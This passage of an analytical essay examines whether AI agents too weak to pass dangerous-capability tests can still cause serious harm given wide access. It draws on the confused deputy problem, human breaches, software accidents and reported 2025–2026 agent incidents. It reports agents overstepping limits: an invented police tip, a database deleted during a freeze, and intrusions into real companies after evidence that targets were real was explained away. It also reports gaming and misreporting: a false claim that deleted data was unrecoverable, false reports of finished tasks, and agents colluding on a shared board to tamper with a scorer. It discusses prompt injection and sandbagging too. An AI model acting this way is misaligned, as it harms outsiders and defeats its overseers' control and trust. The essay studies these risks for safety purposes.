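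Tymshare first tried letting the compiler declare which authority it was acting under, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred having the user hand the program a token that identifies a file and carries the user's right to write to it. A user with no right to the billing records would have no token for them. Hardy calls these tokens "capabilities", a term unrelated to a model's skill. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of the problem.

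Least privilege would have partly solved the problem. If Tymshare had let the compiler write only to the statistics file in that directory, the billing records would have survived. A user could still have ruined the statistics by giving the compiler that file's name, since the compiler needed permission to write to it. Narrow permissions limit the loss to what the deputy needs to write to, which is a large improvement when broader permissions would also expose the company's accounts.

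The break-ins fit this pattern to different degrees. At Target and Colonial, the intruders used stolen logins themselves, so there was no deputy to mislead. The network could not distinguish them from a contractor or an employee. The support worker who reset a password for a Lapsus$ caller was a deputy in Hardy's sense, a person with real authority who used it for a stranger. In both situations, the system checked that the authority was valid but could not check whose purpose it served.

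An AI agent can be either the deputy or the one that misdirects it. The security company Semgrep predicts in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) that AI agents on the web will increase the number of deputies of this kind. For example, a prompt injection can get an agent to use its access for an outsider. A misaligned agent could instead be in the position of Tymshare's user. If it has no access to payments but can send requests to a program that does, and that program acts on any request from inside the company, the agent can move money by naming an account, which takes about as much skill as typing a file name.

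### How skilled the intruders were

The intruders were more skilled than "teenagers with bought passwords" suggests, so their success does not mean that a weak AI agent with a password could do the same.

The intruders used few new techniques. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not see Lapsus$ and its associates use previously unknown software flaws, and they generally preferred well-known tools that other people had built. The Board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) later described their methods as "relatively non-complex". Experts disagreed about the program on Target's tills. A threat-intelligence director at the security company McAfee called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated".

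Other kinds of skill mattered more. The intruders at Target tested their program on a few tills before spreading it to the rest, and revised their data-moving program twice within days of installing it. The Lapsus$ attackers studied how companies organised their staff and handled crises, and could impersonate employees in several languages. Some attacks relied on close knowledge of the target's business and engineering routines. One researcher had seen a future member of Lapsus$ posting about breaking into networks at age 11 or 12, which suggests that a teenager in the group could have had years of practice.

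They were also persistent. In late March 2022, days after news of seven arrests in London, Lapsus$ announced that it was "back from vacation" and posted a screenshot of newly stolen data. Lanterman (2023) notes that a court found an 18-year-old member had leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail. An agent that loses track of its task after an hour would not be this persistent.

Accomplices made up for much of what an individual attacker lacked. DarkSide's owners ran the ransomware as a service and shared the profits with affiliates, who broke into victims' networks, stole data and launched the ransomware. Affiliates didn't need to know how to write ransomware, and Carmakal observed that they varied in technical sophistication. This is evidence that an attacker's environment can replace a particular skill, but weaker evidence that it can replace skill in general, because someone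 still had to choose a victim, find the valuable data and use the ransomware.

These people started with little access and had little technical originality, but they could plan, adapt and persuade. An agent that scored low on tests of those abilities would probably have failed to get from Fazio's billing login to Target's tills. Tymshare's user, who caused the whole loss with one file name, is a better comparison for a weak agent. So are accidents in which simple software did great damage without an intruder.

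### Successes without a failure rate

The cases are also a biased sample, because stolen passwords that lead nowhere do not prompt Senate hearings. Suppose that three stolen logins led to disasters. If criminals had tried 1,000 logins in all, about 1 in 330 would have ended in disaster. If they had tried 10 million, it would have been about 1 in 3.3 million. The inquiries into the three disasters would have the same findings either way. The cases show that an intruder with little access can do great harm, but we cannot use them to estimate how often that happens.

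The Lapsus$ review is slightly better here because it mentions failed intrusions, though it does not count them. The Board chose which organisations to approach from those that had already disclosed an attack, and some victims declined to take part. The Board also complained that companies chronically underreport incidents. The public record therefore omits some successful intrusions as well as most failed ones, and these omissions bias it in opposite directions.

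Some published percentages can be mistaken for the missing rate. The Cyber Safety Review Board quotes a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that 73% of data breaches in the year to October 2022 involved a human element, such as an employee whom an attacker had tricked. Because this is a share of breaches, it doesn't show how often such tricks work. Measuring that would also require counting the tricks that failed. Similarly, a senator at the Colonial hearing recalled testimony that basic precautions could prevent 90% of attacks. If that is right, most attacks are ordinary, but the figure doesn't show how many of them would have become disasters.

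### From intruders to agents

An authorised agent starts with access that intruders have to work for, so an agent with broad access is probably more dangerous than these break-ins suggest. But the break-ins overstate the danger from an agent confined to something like Fazio's billing portal, which would still have to find a way from there to something valuable and would be worse at that than the intruders were.

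Motive is another difference. The intruders at Target and Colonial wanted money, and Lapsus$ seems to have wanted attention and amusement as well. Each group set out to do something its victims would hate. These cases don't show how likely an AI model is to have such an aim, so they can help estimate how much damage a misaligned agent could do but not how many agents are misaligned.

Some of the pressures that eventually stopped the intruders, such as the threat of prison, would not work on an AI agent. The FBI thought that arrests probably explained the fall in Lapsus$ activity by late 2022, and DarkSide's operators said they were closing in May 2021 because of pressure from the police and the United States. An agent's operator can switch it off in seconds, whereas police took months to find a few teenage intruders. But the operator has to notice the problem first, and Target learned of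 its own breach from the Department of Justice a month after the intruders got in.

The main remedy in all three cases, a second step at login, is also poorly suited to a misaligned agent. It keeps out a stranger who has someone else's password, but it doesn't stop an authorized agent from logging in as itself and then doing harm. The measures that would still work apply after login: separating the billing system from the tills, granting permissions for one file instead of a whole directory, and having staff respond to alerts. Target already had the alerts, and making better use of them would have cost it little. Dividing a network or rewriting its permissions is slower and more expensive, and an operator relying on either has to do the work before the agent gets its login.

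## Large accidents caused by simple software with wide reach

Intruders such as Lapsus$ planned, adapted and persuaded people, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from their access and how much from their skill. This is easier to judge with software faults, because a faulty program has no aims and can't adapt. If it does great damage, the cause must lie largely in where it runs and what it can reach. Three cases have good public records: a self-copying program that clogged the early internet in 1988, a stockbroker's botched software installation in 2012, and a security update that crashed millions of computers in 2024.

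### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mainly for researchers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reconstructs the spread hour by hour. Within six hours of the first known run at Cornell, the worm had reached MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton.

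The worm could travel so far because the computers ran similar software and were set up to trust one another. About three-quarters of them ran some version of the UNIX operating system, according to the US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The worm used flaws in two utility programs that came with a common version of UNIX, guessed weak passwords, and exploited a convenience feature that let computers accept each other's users without a password. It met little resistance because it looked like legitimate traffic until it infected a machine (GAO 1989), and because each site handled its own security, often through researchers who managed the computers part-time.

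Morris soon found that the worm was reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected. When two copies were running on one computer, one was supposed to shut down, but one copy in seven skipped this check and kept running. Copies piled up until some machines stopped working. In *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), Spafford concluded that the worm's programmer had probably misunderstood how it would spread, since someone who didn't care would not have included any limits on its growth. He later said the programmer might have meant to clog the network, and thought it unlikely that anyone had started the worm by accident. The worm was therefore only partly an accident, because Morris released it on purpose but probably did not intend so much disruption.

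By 5 a.m. the next day, researchers at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt the worm, and most sites were rid of it within two days. Repair would have been faster if people had been able to communicate. Morris phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions at 3:34 a.m., but the overloaded network delayed the warning for more than 24 hours. Many sites had also disconnected themselves for safety, which cut them off from the fixes, and some were still offline three weeks later.

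The commonly cited figure of 6,000 computers infected by the Morris worm is poorly supported. GAO traced it to press accounts that reportedly applied MIT's estimate for its own machines, 10%, to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, which is consistent with Spafford's statement that the worm affected less than 5% of machines. The same researcher estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million. The bottom of that range must be too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses totaling $172,500, mostly in staff time, even though the worm destroyed no files.

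### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order-routing program turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes. These led to more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013). Knight lost over $460 million.

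The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch for a new feature, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, the switch turned on the old function on that server, and the function kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when the customer's order was complete.

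The program had so much reach because it connected directly to the market and had no automatic spending limit. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders it sent out. The account where the unexplained trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. No second technician had checked the installation, and in the SEC's view a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

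Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to misfire like the eighth. Stopping the orders did not undo the trades, which left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and $3.15 billion of bets against other shares. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, as the *Los Angeles Times* (2013) reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, and eleven months after the accident its parent company combined with another trading firm. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

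Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. This was the first time the SEC had enforced a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. The SEC (2013) wrote in its order that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon to large organisations. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and loads early in start-up. It can monitor the whole machine for malicious programs from there, but a fault there can also crash it. CrowdStrike regularly sends out small files that define the suspicious behaviour Falcon looks for. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent one that crashed Windows computers.

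CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. A type of detection rule introduced that February had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in the first several rules that CrowdStrike sent out, the 21st field accepted any value, so the software never had to check one. A rule in the July file required a specific value in that field. When the software tried to read a 21st value, it read a part of memory it should not have read and crashed.

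Several checks missed the mismatch. An automated validator examined the file, but it also assumed 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the rule type with one sample rule but did not repeat the test for each later rule. It also did not release such files in stages, starting with a few machines, so nothing limited the number of computers a bad file could reach. It has since added both precautions and given customers more control over when they receive the files.

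The faulty file was live for 78 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reports that this period ended at 05:27 UTC. Repair took far longer, because some computers crashed before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave customers a workaround for these machines. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

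Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers ran critical services. The best-known estimate of the cost, in Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), is that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Parametrix monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. Of the $5.4 billion, health care lost $1.94 billion, finance $1.15 billion and air travel $0.86 billion, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

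Parametrix published its estimate five days after the crash, so the figure is approximate. It also omits smaller companies, public bodies and most of the world outside the United States. Even so, CrowdStrike is the only one of the three cases to pass the $1 billion threshold that Barrett and colleagues proposed for severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* nevertheless cites both CrowdStrike and Knight Capital as counter-examples.

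### From accident to deliberate act

The claim that a weak AI agent in the same position could have done the same damage on purpose depends on several premises, and the accidents support some of them much better than others.

These accidents do prove that the access was sufficient to cause the harm. A technician who could install code on Knight's router cost the firm $460 million by mistake, so anyone else with that access could have done the same. The proof applies only to conditions at the time. For example, CrowdStrike has since corrected the miscount, so the July file would now do no harm. The worm is weaker evidence about access, because Morris started with very little access and gained the rest by exploiting flaws he knew about.

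An agent could plausibly have the same access as the technician or the CrowdStrike engineers who wrote the rules. Copying files to eight servers is routine work, and companies give routine work to agents. The harmful actions were also easy, since the technician only had to leave something undone and the CrowdStrike engineers only had to fill in a field. The worm was harder to produce. Spafford called its code mediocre and perhaps even poor, but writing it still took programming skill and knowledge of several security flaws.

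The accidents do not show that a weak agent would have picked out the harmful action from the harmless ones. An agent trying to wreck Knight by skipping a server would have had to know that the old function was still there, that the new feature reused its switch, and that the old function's counter had stopped working seven years earlier. Nobody at Knight had put these facts together, and an agent that scored low on tests of skill probably would not have either, whatever its aims. CrowdStrike's miscount also went unnoticed for five months by people whose job was to find such errors.

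A misaligned agent able to install code on Knight's router would not have needed to find that particular fault. It could have looked for any change that made the router place ruinous orders, and some of those would have been far easier to spot. An agent trying to do harm can also ignore the harmless options, provided it can tell which ones they are. Accidents are not directed at anything, so most faults do little damage and very few cause the worst outcome available. CrowdStrike had sent out several rules of the same type without trouble before the one that failed in July 2024. Knight had another accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after the market opened, but it lost only about $7.5 million, a sixtieth of the later loss.

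How accurately an agent must identify harmful options depends on how rare they are. Suppose an agent could make any of 10,000 changes, of which 10 would be disastrous. A change picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disastrous. If the agent can spot 8 of the 10 disastrous changes but also wrongly marks 5% of the harmless ones as disastrous, it will have about 508 candidates, and picking one of these at random gives it only about a 1.6% chance of causing a disaster. Another agent that spots just 2 of the 10, but wrongly marks only one harmless change in a thousand, will have about 12 candidates and a 1 in 6 chance.

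An agent can therefore overlook most of the harmful actions open to it and still be dangerous, as long as it is seldom wrong about the ones it picks. Recognizing a harmful action takes almost no skill with some kinds of access, such as the right to delete a customer database, but even experts missed the danger in CrowdStrike's 21st field. Accidents are the strongest evidence of what an agent could do deliberately when the harm is obvious to whoever holds the access.

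Ordinary checks are most likely to catch obvious harm. These accidents became large because they got past every check, partly because they looked like normal work. A reviewer who would never notice a missing server might well notice an instruction to buy a billion dollars' worth of shares. A misaligned agent therefore has to find an action that it can recognise as harmful but that the checks will miss, and fewer actions meet that condition than the accidents suggest. How many do depends on the operator. Knight had no second reviewer and no adequate way to stop bad orders as they left the router, so even a crude change might have gone through.

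An accident also does not show how much damage someone could do deliberately with the same access. The experts GAO consulted thought that a few changes could have made the worm erase files, or secretly alter information for weeks. Spafford agreed that adding destructive commands would have been simple for its author. The worm therefore did far less harm than it could have. The gap between actual and possible harm looks smaller for CrowdStrike's fault. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that intruders could not have used the fault to gain greater access or run their own programs. The company has an interest in that finding, but it reports that others have peer-reviewed the analysis. The finding covers only this fault, not what someone with authority to publish the files could do.

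A deliberate act might also last longer than an accident. Knight took 45 minutes and CrowdStrike 78 to stop faults that nobody was trying to prolong. The worm was written to hide, but most sites still removed it within two days. A weak agent would probably survive no longer once people were looking for it. It might therefore get only one chance, but Knight and CrowdStrike each suffered most of their losses from a single bad change.

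The precautions that would have limited these accidents also work against deliberate harm. A second person can reject a harmful change without knowing whether it is a mistake. An automatic cap on Knight's total exposure would have stopped the orders whether a fault or an agent had sent them. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the computers it eventually crashed, and waited, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release only helps with harm that shows up during the wait, as a crash does within minutes, so it would help much less against the slow corruption of records that GAO's experts described.

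## What AI agents have done with live access in 2025 and 2026

Developers and their customers have now connected AI agents to real websites, databases and email accounts, sometimes without knowing it. This has produced some direct evidence of what an agent will do when it picks its own next step, which accidents with faulty software such as Knight's router cannot show because that software has no goal. The clearest case of a small model causing trouble is a false tip about a murder.

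### The false murder tip

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 places the model in the company's "small, fast model class". Anthropic released the model under the lighter of its two sets of safeguards at the time, so it was weakly capable by Anthropic's own tests of dangerous skills. But it was good at coding and operating a computer, and could easily fill in a web form.

On 18 July 2026, an automated test had a copy of Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page, on the Philadelphia police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips. The model submitted the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The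 model had made up the sighting, and the site contained no such description.

Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to an account, enter personal data or send anything destructive. The company later acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A ban on all forms would have been easy to write, but it would also have blocked harmless ones such as search boxes. The model therefore had to judge which submissions were destructive, which is less obvious for a false witness statement than for a delete button.

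The tip did very little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. But Anthropic didn't find the tip in its own test logs until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October and called the delay "unacceptable".

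The spam filter, rather than the model's low skill, kept the harm small, since a stronger model could have sent the same tip. If detectives had read it, it would probably have wasted some of their time, because investigators check tips before acting on them. Anyone could use the form, so the model had no special access and very little leverage.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the tip, also describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server through a basic software flaw, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the intrusions it had reported earlier in the year. Anthropic was rating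 its own model, but press accounts of the tip don't contradict its judgment.

### Whether the tip was misalignment or error

The tip was misalignment under Shah and colleagues' distinction only if the model knew it was doing harm. That is hard to settle because they use "knowingly" in a broad sense.

Haiku 4.5's tip could fairly be called a mistake. The model had been told to perform example tasks, and the obvious task on a page with a tip form is to send a tip. Programmers often fill in test forms with invented details, and one who did so on a live police site by oversight would be careless rather than malicious. The model's tip reads like this kind of filler because it was vague and accused nobody.

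Still, no instruction required the model to lie. It could have chosen another task on the same page or stopped before pressing the button. A model that can write a plausible tip presumably also has the information that false sightings waste police time. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction when the model cannot complete a task as given. That explains the restricted-data cases better than the tip, because nothing stopped the model from doing something harmless instead of sending the tip. But in both, the model prioritised finishing the task over a good reason to stop.

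Earlier tests of Haiku 4.5 do not help much. Anthropic says it did not report full results from its tests for blackmail and similar behaviour because the model often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that is quick to suspect a test might have taken a live website for one in July, which would make the tip more of a mistake, but this is only a guess.

The false tip to the police looks most like mild misalignment that the instructions didn't rule out. Whether it counts as misalignment affects the remedy, though not the harm. A ban on submitting forms would prevent another one, but a model that makes things up to finish a task could still do so in an email or a report.

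### Replit's deleted database

The coding agent that wiped a production database, which Stix and colleagues used as an example of deviation, belonged to Replit, whose software builds applications from plain-English instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out in July 2025 and describing the trial publicly as it happened. By his account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

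The agent built the application through a connection that also gave it access to the live data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep development and live data separate. The agent's false claim that the data could not be restored could have done more harm than the deletion, since a customer who believed it might have given up on data that was still recoverable. The agent may have been mistaken about what Replit's backups could do, rather than lying.

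When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked. Such explanations are weak evidence of why an agent acted, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for anything it has done. The agent was a competent programmer by the standards of July 2025, though models from that time look weak compared with those of late 2026.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* describes a live deployment that Shapira, Wendler and colleagues built in February 2026 to watch agents closely, which outsiders rarely get to do. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Each agent had its own virtual computer, long-term memory, an email account and access to a shared chat server. The agents could run any command on their own machines, some with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own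 instructions. Each had an owner who was supposed to be in charge of it.

Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, some as ordinary users and others trying to make the agents fail. They found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, fell for impersonation and used computing resources without limit. They also passed unsafe practices on to each other, and in several cases falsely reported that they had finished a task.

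In the first case study, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a password secret from Ash's owner. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. She kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset its whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She agreed, and confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash reset the account and lost access to its mail, but the password remained accessible.

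Ash was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because it used its owner's authority on behalf of a stranger. Neither side needed technical skill, since the researcher only had to keep asking. Ash lacked permission to do the small thing she wanted but had permission to do something much more destructive. An operator who withholds a minor permission but leaves a major one in place may therefore make an agent more dangerous.

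The study has limits, most of which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. They set out to show that such failures exist and did not measure how often they happen. They also removed restrictions that OpenClaw normally applies and ignored its security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. People started most of the agents' actions. A careful business would probably have seen fewer failures, though some businesses install free software without reading the security advice.

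The agents ran on capable models, four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, which the team chose for their strong performance at coding and similar work. Yet the agents were surprisingly bad at working alone. They needed a lot of help to open their email accounts, rarely scheduled tasks without being told to, and tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners wanted them to proceed without any. One agent, told to check its email and reply where appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered. Most of the breaches came from poor judgement about whose orders to follow, which coding tests do not measure. A weaker model with the same access might well have done as badly, but the team did not try one.

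### Anthropic's four intrusions

More capable models have broken into systems that nobody had connected them to. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It found a fourth incident in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to the assessment it published in September.

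Each test asked the model to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests had noticed.

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
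| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly explained the signs away and carried on |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet assessed this case in depth |

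The environment contributed a great deal by providing an open connection, an instruction to attack something, and victims with poor security. Anthropic found that the models in the first three incidents used only basic techniques, exploiting lapses such as weak passwords. Mythos 5's package also spread through PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It was available for about an hour, and other people's computers downloaded and ran it automatically. One of them belonged to the security company, which Mythos 5 had not set out to attack.

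The models still needed skill, above all the ability to keep going, because techniques that are basic on their own can be hard to combine. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 hit several obstacles getting the account it needed to publish the package, and tried alternatives until one worked. A model that loses track of its task after an hour would probably have stopped at the first or second obstacle, even with the same open connection.

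In its July report, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had reasoned that everything they reached was part of a simulation. By its September report, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased in favour of continuing, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most re-runs.

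The company called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own, tried to hide what they had done or worked with other agents. This misalignment was narrow, but it was enough to do real damage to outsiders. In a later replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in the replication.

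### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which a model has to attack a piece of software through a given flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without communicating with the others. Many of them had an impossible task because the flaw they were given did not allow an attack, which the makers of the tests had not realised.

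METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructed what followed in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they shared an internal software store with the others, and one of them turned it into a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part, sending over 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

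Most of the traffic was about cheating. The agents quickly found out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they set up projects to fool or tamper with it. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments made while it was active. Around 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about.

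By July 2026, agents could get methods from one another that each would otherwise have had to work out alone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that one agent found login details for Hugging Face and later worked out a way to get data from its servers. Hundreds of other agents were using that method within hours. The first agent needed considerable skill, but the others needed much less because they could copy its method. Other agents can therefore be part of an agent's leverage. A weak agent that shares a channel with a strong one may be able to do things it could never have worked out itself, though this has not been observed. The agents that copied the Hugging Face method were highly capable, and most ran on the same unreleased model, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". GPT-5.6 Sol accounted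 for only about 5% of the activity.

The incident also shows copies failing together. The shared trigger was an impossible task, and the message board spread the response from one agent to the next. But the 1,200 agents on the board were well under a tenth of all those launched, so the incident fell some way short of the extreme case, where a single trigger sets off every copy.

Two METR staff and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to go through more than a thousand very long transcripts. They looked at how the agents under investigation behaved, but did not examine how far the attackers got into Hugging Face or a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Their figures for participation are therefore much better evidence than anything they could say about the damage.

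### Unauthorised actions in British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 test runs, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

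A run can include more than one such action, so at most 19 of the 122 runs, or about 16%, were affected. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not comparable because the Institute counted any unauthorised action, while Anthropic counted intrusions into real organisations. Most of the runs Anthropic reviewed may also never have had a working internet connection. A failure rate means little without a description of what the agent could reach and what its testers counted.

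### Weak and strong models compared

The documented harm from weak models is mostly small. Haiku 4.5 sent a tip that nobody read, and Lemkin got his data back. The serious intrusions came from models among the most capable of their time. No incident, whether the model was weak or strong, is known to have killed anyone or caused losses near the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues proposed as a threshold for severe harm.

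These cases don't establish that weakness kept the harm down, because they differ in more than skill. The strong models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the safeguards that developers add to their public products. Haiku 4.5 had instructions to do harmless tasks on web pages. Nobody has published a comparison in which a weak and a strong model got the same task with the same open connection. The weak model would probably have had less success at breaking in, given how many hours the intrusions took, but that is no reason to expect it to do less damage to a database it could already delete.

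The agents' surroundings also did much to limit the harm. A spam filter stopped the tip, and a working backup saved the database. No published case involves a misbehaving weak agent with access like that of CrowdStrike's engineers, who could send one file to millions of computers. There is therefore no published evidence on the combination of low skill and very wide reach, which matters most here.

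Detection is uneven as well. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own test logs, and most companies that use agents have neither the staff nor the motive for a search on that scale. Victims are not a dependable source either. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. A business may likewise be unaware that its cheap agent has altered some customer records.

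## The argument that a model too weak to cause harm is safe

An inability argument says that a model could not cause a catastrophe because it lacks the skill. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) noted that AI companies were relying mainly on this kind of argument to show that their models could not cause a catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* calls it the implicit argument behind any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. A company that releases an agent because it did badly on tests of dangerous skills is relying on an inability argument, even if no one has written it down.

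### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Causing the harm requires certain skills.
2. If the model had those skills, good tests would reveal them.
3. The tests have not revealed them.
4. So the model lacks the skills.
5. So the model cannot cause the harm, whatever its aims.

The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. It is appealing because it applies to a model "whatever its aims", so it doesn't require evidence that those aims are good. Nobody can yet establish what a model would do in every situation, and Balesni and colleagues thought that arguments from a model's good aims were too immature to support a safety case.

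Tests can miss skills, because a model may do much better with a different prompt or better supporting software, and a sophisticated model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can respond by training the model on worked examples of the task, since a model that still fails probably cannot do it. This check is imperfect, but it should work best on weak models, which are unlikely to keep up a pretence through a long series of tests. The argument also assumes that the harm requires skills the agent lacks, and for a weak agent this is more doubtful than the assumption that tests measure its skills accurately.

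The skill needed to cause a given harm depends on the agent's environment. Let c be the model's skill, and let r(s) be the minimum skill needed to cause the harm in environment s. (A single number for skill is a simplification, because a model's skill varies across tasks.) The model cannot cause the harm in environment s if c < r(s). To show that it cannot cause the harm in any environment where it might run, a developer has to show that c is below the lowest r(s) among those environments.

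Suppose the harm is the deletion of every account in a company, and skill is scored from 0 to 100. An agent with only a web browser might need a skill of 70, because it would have to break in. An agent with an ordinary employee's login might need 40, and one with the administrator's password might need 5. A model with a skill of 30 could therefore delete the accounts if it had the administrator's password, but not in the other two cases. If the developer required stronger safeguards only for models with a skill of 60 or more, the rule would cover every model able to break in, but it would miss weaker models that could delete the accounts with a login the company had given them.

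### Unable in any realistic setting

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious form of the argument, which is that an AI system could not cause an unacceptable outcome "in any realistic setting", even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. A developer who could show this would not need to examine an agent's surroundings, because the claim already covers every realistic one.

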